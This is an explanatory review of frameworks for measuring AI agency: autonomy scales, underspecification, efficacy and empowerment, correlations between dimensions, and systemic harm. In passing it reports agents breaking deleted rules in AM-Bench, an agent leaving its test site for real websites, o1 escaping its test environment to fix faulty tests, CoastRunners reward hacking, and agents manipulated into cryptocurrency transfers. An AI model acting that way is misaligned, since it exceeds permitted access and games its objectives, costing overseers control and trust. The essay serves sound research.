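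The board recommended that designers specify who is responsible for each function and allow that responsibility to shift during a mission. Bradshaw and colleagues agree and add several objections, including that the levels do not always have a clear order. Suppose one bill-paying program makes every payment without asking but always reports it afterwards, while another asks before large payments but never mentions small ones. The first is at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The second is at level 5 for large bills and level 8 for small ones, so neither is more autonomous overall.

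Another objection is that automating part of a job changes the rest of it. An employee who used to pay bills may now have to watch for unusual payments, which takes different skills and may be harder to do well. A higher level on a scale doesn't mean that the program gives that employee enough information to notice a mistake. Bradshaw and colleagues consider this especially important for highly capable machines, because people may not understand what the machines are doing or when they need help.

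Autonomy scales are also inconsistent with one another, as War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* observes. Depending on the scale, level 3 can mean that an agent relies on its principal for critical decisions, asks its user for advice, or acts under supervision. A buyer therefore learns very little from the label "level 3 autonomy" without knowing which scale it refers to.

Human-factors researchers still disagree about how much of the older approach is worth keeping. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models of types and levels of automation may not describe or predict how operators behave in complex systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach he helped develop and argues that changing the model can address some of the doubts about using it in design.

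The criticism applies most strongly to giving a whole system a single level and to treating each level as the next stage of technical progress. It applies less to using levels to record permission. A company has to tell its staff what an agent may do, and Zheng and colleagues chose five levels partly so that engineers, lawyers and risk managers could all apply them. But the company would need to set a level for each kind of action. Its agent could have A4 for drafting emails, A3 for editing a shared database and A2 for paying suppliers, while its capability rating stayed the same.

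## Underspecified tasks and direct impact on the world

A company that lets an AI agent pay its suppliers also has to decide how precisely to specify the task. It could tell the agent to "pay invoice 412 from the main account on Friday", which leaves almost nothing to work out, or to "keep our suppliers happy and our bank charges low", which leaves nearly everything to the agent. With either instruction, the company could require approval for each payment or let the agent pay without it.

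Chan and colleagues score underspecification, or how far a system can work out how to reach a given goal without being told, separately from directness of impact, or how far it acts without a human in between. Other sets of dimensions often combine the two under autonomy. A system can have one without the other. A fixed formula that automatically rejects loan applications acts directly but follows explicit rules. An AI system that devises a merger plan for a board to vote on chooses its own method, but the plan is carried out only if the board approves it.

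### The principal names the end

People delegate tasks so that they don't have to fully specify how to do them. A homeowner who hires a plumber to stop a leak leaves the plumber to work out how. Writing detailed instructions would take the knowledge the homeowner is paying for. A familiar weakness of this arrangement is that the plumber knows more than the homeowner about what the job needs and may earn more by doing extra work.

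Chan and colleagues apply this principal-agent relationship to AI, and think even software that only makes predictions can be said to have incentives. For example, a program trained to predict what people will like could do well by shifting their interests instead of predicting them better, a method nobody would have specified or ruled out.

On this definition, underspecification is a property of the system, not of the request. Giving a thermostat a vague request, such as to keep the family comfortable, does not make it more of an agent, because it still only switches the heating on and off.

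### Open methods and unclear goals

A request can state an exact goal but leave the method open. "Get this parcel to Leeds by noon tomorrow" allows any route that gets it there in time. "Sort out this parcel" leaves the goal itself unclear, and even an agent that is very good at deliveries can't tell from those words whether the sender wants the parcel posted, repacked or returned. Chan and colleagues' definition takes the goal as given, so it covers only the first kind of request.

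Researchers who test agents use "underspecified" more broadly. In *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a request is underspecified if it lacks critical information of any kind, and semantically ambiguous if it has several valid readings. The missing information may concern the goal, the constraints, the inputs (such as which database to use) or the context (such as who "the team" is). An agent that fails because nobody named the database may still be very good at finding its own methods.

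### Measuring what the principal leaves open

The length of the instructions is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how underspecified a task is. "Print page 3" is short and leaves nothing open, while a forty-page building contract may describe the finished house in detail and still let the builder choose how to build it.

A better measure would compare the number of possible methods with the number of acceptable ones. Suppose a courier has six stops, which can go in 720 different orders, and five of those orders meet every customer's deadline. A random order would succeed once in 144 tries, so the system has to supply log₂ 144, or about 7.2 bits, of the decision. If the dispatcher fixes the first three stops, only six orders remain. If exactly one of them meets every deadline, the system has to supply log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If all 720 orders were acceptable, the system would have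 to supply 0 bits, because any random choice would succeed.

This calculation works for small puzzles, but nobody could list every way to carry out a request like "find us a cheaper supplier". The count would also depend on whether two slightly different emails were treated as different methods.

Pu and colleagues compare results rather than count methods. They start with tasks that agents can do, delete a piece of information, and run an agent several times on what remains. If every run fails, the information was critical. If some runs succeed and the results vary, the task is "divergent". If every run reaches the same successful result, the deletion was harmless because the agent could infer what was missing. They also remove cases where the deletion creates a different but valid task. For example, deleting the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a valid request for all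 users.

Given three attempts at each task in one set, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once on 100% of tasks with full instructions, 60.5% after one deletion from the instructions, and 38.7% after two. GPT-5.2's rates were 100%, 44.7%, and 40.3%. Researchers could turn these figures into a score for underspecification in Chan and colleagues' sense, since they show how much detail a system can do without. But they would have to delete only instructions about method, because even a very capable agent can't guess missing facts such as an account number.

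### Finishing the job by the wrong means

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the method. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version gave full instructions, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The study tested five models in four scaffolds, in 20,160 runs, and checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it followed the rules stated in the full instructions. The table gives the results for missing information.

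| What was missing | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0% |

Without the constraints, the agents still knew what to produce and were about as likely to produce it, but every run that finished the task broke a rule. This is partly due to the design, because the researchers supplied tools that reached protected information and then judged the agents by rules they had deleted. A new employee might have made the same mistake. Still, the result shows that an agent can find a method that works without finding one the principal would accept, and Chan and colleagues' definition covers only whether the agent reaches the goal.

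Performance with full instructions was also a poor guide to performance without them. The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked highest of the five when they had all the information, but fourth and fifth on average when some of it was ambiguous or missing.

### Whether agents ask

How often agents asked for missing information depended heavily on the scaffold. In three of the four scaffolds Huang and colleagues tested, agents asked in only about 9% to 11% of runs with incomplete instructions, while in the fourth they asked in 26.6%. Nobody answered these questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as failing. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent has little reason to ask about a constraint if nothing suggests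 that one exists.

How often a model asks questions is weak evidence about the model on its own, because the rates vary so much. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. The share of runs in which a model used it ranged from 0% for Gemini 3 Flash on programming tasks to 97% for GPT-5.2 on tasks that required various online tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the prompt described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive.

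Even similar tests can produce different results. On office tasks in a simulated company, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked a question in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) drew its tasks from the same collection and reports 52%, 23% and 0% for the same models. The models ranked in the same order, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have met a threshold such as "asks at least half the time" only in the first test.

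The timing of questions also matters, because an agent may act on a wrong guess before it asks. In the second study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question about halfway through their work on average.

Asking more questions does not always improve results. On the online-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points from being able to ask, although GPT-5.2 asked considerably more questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models they only prompted to clarify either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to help. They propose training that rewards each question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. A useful test would score whether the agent asked when it needed to and whether the answer helped.

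### Directness and the factory robot

Directness is easier to observe, since a researcher can look at an agent's tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort 177,436 publicly available tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something outside the agent, for example by sending an email or steering a drone. Action tools' share of downloads, a proxy for use, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with Claude's sorting 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7, which is fairly good reliability.

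Stein measures what a tool can do, whereas Chan and colleagues ask whether a human intervenes. If someone must approve every email, the agent has an action tool but little directness. Download counts also don't measure how often agents use a tool.

Chan and colleagues describe the factory robot as autonomous without agency. This is a harder case because they also say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. The robot's task is not underspecified, which could justify saying that it has little agency, but "no agency" is a binary verdict that fits badly with a graded account.

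One way to reconcile the two claims is to count only effects outside the factory. A bad weld injures a driver only after an inspector has passed the car and a dealer has sold it, so the robot's impact on the driver is indirect. But the robot could also injure a worker directly by hitting them with its arm. How direct its impact is therefore depends on which effect the researcher is considering.

Frameworks that score efficacy give a different result. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the robot rates at least E.3, higher than ChatGPT-3.5, because the robot changes physical objects. A safety inspector would probably prefer this rating. Chan and colleagues' assessment is more useful to someone asking whether the robot might do something its designers had not planned.

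### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify a system's impact by how much it can change its environment and by whether that environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A constrained system can take few actions or has only small, local and temporary effects. An intermediate one can make substantial and lasting changes, and a comprehensive one has close to full control of its environment. A simulated environment has strict boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the system affects reality only through people, and in a physical one it acts on objects directly.

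| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

A medical AI that suggests diagnoses to a doctor works in a mediated environment. Its suggestions can lead to substantial, lasting changes in treatment, so it belongs in the intermediate row and rates E.3. A device that adjusts a patient's insulin acts physically but is tightly constrained to a narrow range set by the doctor, so it also rates E.3. If the device could choose among many drugs and doses, it would move to the intermediate row and rate E.4.

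Above the bottom row, the matrix assigns levels by addition. Constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 1, 2 and 3, a mediated environment adds 1, and a physical one adds 2. Both scales are ordinal, so a step on one may not equal a step on the other. As a result, a program with complete control of a video game gets the same E.3 rating as the insulin device, although only the device could kill someone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as initial guidance and accept that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

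### Empowerment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that researchers could measure impact with empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* in 2005. They treated an agent's actions as messages sent through the world to its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, or the most information it can carry:

𝔈 = max I(A; S) = max [ H(S) − H(S | A) ].

A is the action, or sequence of actions, and S is the later observation. H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions.

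Suppose a robot stands in a room with four doors, each leading to a different room it can recognise. If its controls are reliable, H(S | A) is 0 and its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, it has three distinguishable outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If every door is locked, its empowerment is 0 bits. If the four rooms are different but faulty controls send the robot through the chosen door 70% of the time and through each of the others 10% of the time, H(S | A) is about 1.36 bits and its empowerment falls to about 0.64 bits.

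Having more actions helps only if they lead to different results. *Empowerment: An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes an agent on a grid that can move in four directions or stay still. Over two steps it has 5² = 25 action sequences, but in open space these lead to only 13 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. At the end of a narrow corridor it can reach only three squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

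Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it chooses to do. This is useful for assessing risk, since an agent with access to a bank account has the same empowerment whether or not it ever makes a payment. But empowerment doesn't measure how much the outcomes matter, so a switch for a lamp and a switch for a city's power supply each give 1 bit of empowerment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add the environment to their matrix to account for importance, but their empowerment scale has another problem. It runs from 0 to 1, and they call anything from 0.67 upwards comprehensive. Klyubin and colleagues measure empowerment in bits, which can exceed 1, so a researcher would have to divide by some maximum to use the scale. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives one possible maximum, the number of steps multiplied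 by log₂ of the number of available actions. Dividing by that maximum gives a working lamp switch a score of 1, which counts as comprehensive.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts the idea to agents that read and write text. It measures "effective empowerment", which depends on the actions an agent actually takes, not on the best possible choice. The method converts text into numerical representations so that two descriptions of the same situation count as one outcome. In three of four groups of web-browsing tasks, models with higher effective empowerment tended to perform better.

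In one exception, a model scored high on tasks involving a copy of the website Reddit partly because it left the test site for real websites in 40% of its runs. In another, a test of customer service for a shop, the weaker models scored higher because they invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. Both kinds of action produced varied results without helping with the task.

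Song and colleagues also hid a website's administrator password and had agents look for it. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when agents entered valid login details and about −0.09 when they entered invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The difference suggests that developers could use the measure to notice when an agent gains new powers, without listing in advance every action that might grant them.

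### A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users

A chatbot that can only talk has low directness, because a person always decides whether to act on its answers. But if it has 300 million daily users and changes what one in a thousand of them does, it influences 300,000 decisions a day. Its mistakes may not cancel out, since the same model can give the same bad advice to everyone.

A system's rating on the efficacy matrix depends on how much of its use the rater counts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2, which is reasonable for a single conversation. A rater who considered the whole service could argue for comprehensive impact in a mediated environment, which is E.4, the same level as a Waymo car.

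Empowerment would not capture most of this influence. Klyubin and colleagues count only what an agent itself can perceive and reject a "god's eye view". If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking a medicine and never hears from them again, that effect adds nothing to the chatbot's empowerment score. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over what others believe and decide.

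It seems best to leave the chatbot's directness rating low and record its reach separately, including how often people follow its advice without checking. A person who copies out whatever the chatbot recommends does stand between the chatbot and the world, but provides very little protection.

### An agent that moves money

An agent that makes payments without anyone's approval has high directness, but, like Claude Code editing a live website, it fits none of the matrix's three environments. If its impact were intermediate, it would rate E.2, E.3 or E.4, depending on which column the rater chose.

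Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by whether changes persist, whether they can be undone and how they affect others. These criteria favour putting a cryptocurrency transfer in the physical column, because it persists, is often impossible to reverse and can ruin the currency's owner. Stein reports that criminals have already manipulated AI agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Adding a fourth column for direct digital action would be a simple improvement.

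Stein's method easily classifies a payment tool as an action tool, but it is less precise about the stakes. It rates them by the occupation the tool supports, using a survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people, reputations and money. Two payment tools for the same occupation could therefore get the same rating even if one had a limit of £5 and the other £5 million.

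Empowerment has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Suppose an agent can pay a fixed sum to any one of 1,024 suppliers and see which payment went through. Its empowerment is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, whether the sum is £1 or £1 million. If it can also choose between those two amounts, it has 2,048 possible outcomes, and its empowerment rises by only one bit, to 11. A risk manager would learn more from the agent's spending limit.

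## Whether the dimensions vary independently

An agent that pays suppliers without approval may also plan its own work and handle many kinds of request. If high scores always came together, a profile would contain little more information than a single score. "Independent" has three meanings here, and height and weight illustrate them:

- Two dimensions are logically independent if a system could score high on either one and low on the other. A person can be tall and light, or short and heavy.
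- They are causally independent if raising one does not raise the other. Height and weight fail this test, because a child who grows taller usually gets heavier.
- They are statistically independent if one score doesn't help to predict the other among systems that exist. Height and weight fail again, because taller adults tend to weigh more.

### High on one dimension and low on another

A researcher can show that two dimensions are logically independent by finding two systems whose order on one dimension is reversed on the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four profiles contain such examples for five of the six pairs of dimensions. AlphaGo rates above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but below it on the other three dimensions, which covers the three pairs that include autonomy. The Waymo car rates above ChatGPT-3.5 on efficacy and goal complexity but below it on generality, which covers two more.

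Efficacy and goal complexity, the remaining pair, never rank two of these systems in opposite orders, but they do so for the device that adjusts a patient's insulin and AlphaGo. The device rates E.3 for efficacy but plausibly only GC.1 for goal complexity, because its goal is to keep blood sugar within a range. AlphaGo rates E.1 and GC.2.

The dimensions vary less independently at the ends of the scales. A system at G.5 can do every cognitive task that people can. Some of those tasks involve balancing many subgoals, so the system could not also be at GC.1. A system at A.0 can act only as its principal dictates, so it could not act on its own goals even if it could generate them.

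Some researchers also doubt that planning and goal-directedness can vary independently. Nate Soares argued in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) that success at long tasks and "wanting" are more or less the same thing. A system wants something in this sense if it keeps steering towards it despite obstacles. The world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan a long project fully in advance, so a system that finishes one must keep adjusting its course towards the goal.

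The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system may be good at working out which action would produce the most of X without wanting X. It might answer equally well about Y, so a user could change what it pursues by changing the prompt. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program plans well but does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board.

Part of this dispute is about whether to score a language model alone or together with its scaffold. The model alone may pursue nothing in particular, while the combined system persistently pursues whatever goal the user has set. Soares is probably right that long, unpredictable tasks require this kind of persistence. But that doesn't mean the system has a goal that would outlast the task or that the user couldn't change, and the safety worry depends mainly on goals of that kind.

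### Improvements that raise several dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe how particular additions to a model change its profile. Better reasoning can raise both autonomy and goal complexity, because the system gets past more obstacles without help. Memory raises goal complexity by letting the system carry out a sequence of actions over time, and plausibly raises autonomy too, since the system doesn't need people to remind it of earlier steps. Tools raise efficacy, and tools that provide outside knowledge can also raise goal complexity.

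The same improvement can raise two dimensions without either one raising the other. Removing an approval requirement increases an agent's autonomy, in the sense of permission, but not the complexity of the goals it can handle.

Agency may also increase without anyone intending it, which Chan and colleagues call emergent agency. Developers train language models to predict text, yet the models have also picked up arithmetic and the ability to learn from a few examples. Telling a model to think step by step greatly improves its sequential reasoning, which is useful for long tasks. Chan and colleagues also cite AdA, a system that adapts to unfamiliar problems in a simulated 3D world as quickly as people do, without instructions on how to solve them.

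These examples mostly concern long-term planning and underspecification. General capability therefore links the dimensions that describe a model more closely to each other than to directness of impact, which depends on what people let the model do.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the stronger claim that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some faulty tests. The incident shows that a model can find a way to complete a task that nobody had planned for, but a single case can't establish how often training for effectiveness makes models more driven.

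### Why tools might become agents

People may choose to give capable systems more freedom. Chan and colleagues expect companies to profit from agents that need less human labour and that find solutions people would miss, as AlphaGo did with a puzzling move when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Armed forces may also fear that human decisions will slow them down against a rival.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* supports the economic argument with Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process:

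speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Here h is the share of the original time that a human step takes, and s is how many times faster everything else becomes. If a person takes up half the time in a trading system, h is 0.5, so even an infinitely fast program could at most double the overall speed.

The pressure to remove the person who checks an AI's work grows as the AI improves. Suppose a system takes 90 minutes to write a report and an employee takes 10 minutes to check it. Dropping the check would save a tenth of the time. If a better system writes the report in one minute, the check takes up 10 of the 11 minutes, and dropping it would make the process 11 times faster.

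Advanced chess, in which people play with computer help, shows how the human role can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including misclicks.

Chess players can test whether a human check is still worthwhile more freely than a hospital can, because they know the result within hours and a loss does little harm. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, and links to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that specialised tools will win economically. However, benchmarks add to the pressure on developers to concentrate on automation, Feng and colleagues suggest, because they reward agents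 for finishing tasks alone.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can match a tool by taking no outside action, and can do better whenever acting helps. It can also choose what to learn from. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

But many of the "actions" in the intelligence argument take place inside the software, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or which examples to train on. These choices can make a system more capable without giving it any direct effect on the world. AlphaGo's self-play, for example, happened entirely in simulation. The intelligence argument therefore gives much less reason than the economic one to expect directness to rise with capability.

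Safin and Balta describe a "supertool" that can change official records but acts only when a person triggers each step. They advise giving agents less power when they are less supervised. If companies followed this advice, autonomy and power would be negatively correlated among deployed systems, even though better models made both easier to increase. Researchers could not identify either cause from the correlation alone.

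### What four systems can show

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two dimensions order a group of systems. It runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for the same order. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's preprint, the ranks of AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Waymo car, from lowest to highest, are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for efficacy. They are 1, 2, 3.5 and 3.5 for goal complexity, because the last two systems tie. The average rank is 2.5 in both cases, so

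ρ = Σ(aᵢ − 2.5)(bᵢ − 2.5) / √[Σ(aᵢ − 2.5)² × Σ(bᵢ − 2.5)²] = 4.5 / √(5 × 4.5) ≈ 0.95.

The same calculation gives −0.5 for autonomy and generality. These figures do not necessarily mean that efficacy and goal complexity nearly always rise together, or that autonomous systems tend to be narrow.

Neither conclusion is reliable. One in 12 random orderings of the four goal-complexity ratings would produce a correlation as high as 0.95, and any of the six pairs of dimensions could show such a coincidence. Adding the insulin device, rated E.3 and GC.1, reduces the correlation to 0.5. The correlation between autonomy and generality depends heavily on one debatable rating. It would change from −0.5 to about 0.32 if AlphaGo were rated A.1 instead of A.3.

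Wissuchek and Zschech's typology raises a similar problem. They scored four systems by hand on eight dimensions, which they grouped into cognitive agency (how a system thinks) and environmental agency (how it perceives and acts). Each group is scored out of 12, and they counted 6 or more as high.

| System | Cognitive agency | Environmental agency |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 7 (high) | 3 (low) |
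| Copilot Agents | 5 (low) | 6 (high) |
| Copilot Chat | 4 (low) | 2 (low) |
| Operator | 8 (high) | 6 (high) |

The rank correlation between the two totals is 0.63, but the correlation between the high and low labels is 0 because each combination appears once. The table illustrates four types of system, so it can't show how common each type is. All four systems have the same score for knowledge scope, so the correlation between that dimension and any other is undefined.

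### Risk and autonomy in use

For a 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic researchers had Claude estimate the risk and autonomy of individual tool calls by customers' agents, then plotted the averages for clusters of similar tasks. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of the study, reports that risk and autonomy were largely independent across clusters. Most clusters were low-risk, while autonomy varied more widely.

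Cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk. According to Anthropic's caption, which MarketNews reproduces, only a few clusters scored high on both. One cluster involving backdoors (hidden ways into software) scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) notes that Anthropic believes many of the high-risk clusters are tests rather than real use, but cannot reliably tell the two apart.

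Risk overlaps with efficacy, but it also depends on who is using the system and what could go wrong, so it is not a dimension of agency. The low score for cryptocurrency trading is surprising because such payments can be hard to reverse, though the sums may have been small or the trades simulated.

Having Claude assign both scores could create a false correlation. If it tended to rate a call as riskier whenever no human seemed to be involved, risk and autonomy would rise together even if the real danger did not. Random errors have the opposite effect:

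observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of risk × reliability of autonomy).

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If reliability were 0.6 for both scores, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.42. The small range of risk scores would probably weaken the correlation further. The plot is good evidence that people run many low-risk tasks with little supervision, but it doesn't show that risk and autonomy are unrelated. There may be few high-risk, high-autonomy clusters because people deliberately keep control when more is at stake.

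### A general factor in ability

Researchers know much more about how abilities vary together, because they have tested many language models on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories, so a model that does well in one subject usually does well in others.

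Factor analysis looks for hidden quantities that could explain these patterns. With a single factor, the model is

score of system i on benchmark j = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the system's general ability (the factor), the "loading" λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark's scores depend on that ability, and eᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If the scores and the factor are standardized, λⱼ² is the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the factor explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor explained more than 57% of the variation in each benchmark's scores.

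Other analyses have found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation, and an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In the earlier study, comprehension still correlated with the other two factors, at 0.43 and 0.51. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that cover too few kinds of ability.

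Some evidence suggests that agentic ability varies separately from general capability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one component captured about half the variation in scores. A second, of borderline significance, separated models good at office work and controlling computers from those good at vision and very hard mathematics. Several Claude models scored highest on this second component, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

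The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) also identifies a separate axis for agentic capabilities. Its four axes predicted missing scores better than a single index did. However, the data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-takers and benchmarks, and the researchers arrived at one set of axes only after adding assumptions, such as that each new model in a family probably improves on the last.

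Other results suggest that agentic abilities are closely linked. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a preliminary correlation of 0.95 between scores on a simple test of adaptability and scores on SWE-bench, which tests models on real programming problems. Adaptability, one of the four components of agenticness in OpenAI's set, may therefore be hard to separate in practice from the ability to complete complicated work.

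Among language models, then, goal complexity, generality and the ability to work unaided probably rise together. Benchmarks don't provide evidence that permission or the importance of the environment rises with them. Anthropic found that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, which is some reason to expect permission to vary separately. The general factor might also be much weaker in a wider group of systems that included, for example, AlphaGo, which can beat a champion at Go but can't answer questions about chemistry.

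Release dates can also inflate the correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.73 with each other and 0.8 with release date. The correlation that remains after allowing for date is

(0.73 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.25.

A strong correlation between benchmark scores has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". Under the deep explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves them all. Under the contingent explanation, developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar either way, but work on programming alone would improve a model's mathematics only if the deep explanation were correct. Epoch AI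 treats Claude's uneven strengths as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

### Correlation from overlapping definitions

Two dimensions will also rise together if their definitions overlap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels run from a single automated task at A.1 to all tasks at A.5, so they partly measure generality. Autonomy also overlaps with efficacy. If a hospital lets a medical AI give treatment directly instead of advising a doctor, the AI may gain a level of autonomy, and its efficacy rises from E.3 to E.4 simply because it has moved from a mediated to a physical environment.

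A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one score is S + U and another is S + V, where S is the content they share. If S, U and V are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the scores is

variance of S / (variance of S + variance of U) = 1/2.

A researcher could find this correlation of 0.5 even if nothing distinctive about one dimension had any connection with the other.

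Wissuchek and Zschech reduced this problem by merging some overlapping dimensions, such as action space and interactivity. But memory still counts towards two of their dimensions, so adding it can raise a system's score on both.

The way dimensions are defined can also hide a connection between them. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness already adjusts for ability, which is useful for studying effort. But even if that score had a low correlation with ability, more capable systems could still be more likely to pursue long and difficult goals. Epoch AI's second component is calculated to have no correlation with the first, so the lack of correlation is not evidence that the two are independent.

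### What a proper test would need

Testing whether the dimensions are statistically independent would require a well-defined group of systems, such as every agent on sale in a given year, and a random sample from it. Researchers would also have to decide whether to score models, models in their scaffolds, or deployments. The sample would have to be fairly large, because with 30 systems an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.73. With 100 systems, the interval narrows to about 0.34 to 0.63.

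Each dimension would need its own measurement method, and raters should not see a system's other scores. For example, researchers could measure permission with the code inspection proposed in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, and goal complexity by giving a system tasks with increasing numbers of conflicting subgoals. They would also need to score some systems twice to estimate reliability, and compare systems of similar age.

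Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether one dimension raises another. They could build eight versions of an agent from one model, one for each combination of having or lacking memory, a web browser and an approval requirement, then score every version on every dimension. If adding memory improved both the agent's handling of complex goals and its ability to work unaided, they would know that one change had raised both. Measuring economic pressure would take longer, because researchers would have to follow the same companies as models improved and record when those companies stopped asking people to approve the work.

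## Whether more agentic systems cause a distinctive kind of harm

When nobody approves each of an AI system's decisions, its mistakes can add up before anyone notices. Chan and colleagues chose their four characteristics with this danger in mind. They argue that more agentic systems will cause harm that spreads through society, appears late and is hard to trace, and that people may lose much of their collective power to govern themselves. They treat this harm as separate from bugs, since a system could cause it without malfunctioning.

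### The argument step by step

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. More agentic systems need less human labour and may find better solutions, so people will trust them with more decisions.
2. People give these systems a goal but no method, so a system may reach the goal by means nobody considered.
3. The systems make long series of decisions that depend on one another, so studying a single decision may not reveal the overall plan.
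4. Harm can therefore build up from many small decisions, and people may struggle to find its cause.
5. As the systems take over important functions, power either drifts away from people in general or collects among the few who control the systems.

Even low-stakes decisions can do serious damage when a system repeats them across many people. A billing system that overcharged a million customers by £1 a month would take £12 million a year, although each customer would lose only £12.

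The first two steps are fairly well supported. For the first, experienced Claude Code users already let it act without approval more often than beginners do. For the second, Chan and colleagues cite a case of reward hacking in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Developers rewarded a program for its score, expecting it to finish the race, but it learned to score highly by driving in circles forever.

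However, steps 1 to 3 are not enough to establish step 4. A system could use surprising methods for years and harm only one person. For the harm to be systemic, the system must also affect many people, or many copies of it must make the same mistake. None of the four characteristics measures either of these conditions.

In step 5, a government might deliberately hand tax policy to an AI system, or separate organisations might each delegate a little more because the risk looks small to each. Chan and colleagues cite the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that political authority is legitimate only if people can understand why it makes its decisions. An AI system whose plans nobody could follow would not meet that condition, even if its policies were good.

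Power could instead collect among what sociologists have called the "coding elite", which includes software developers, technology executives and investors. Large companies can best afford the computing power that makes systems more agentic, and they could use such systems to run more of society. Chan and colleagues stress that people would choose to give up this power and could choose otherwise.

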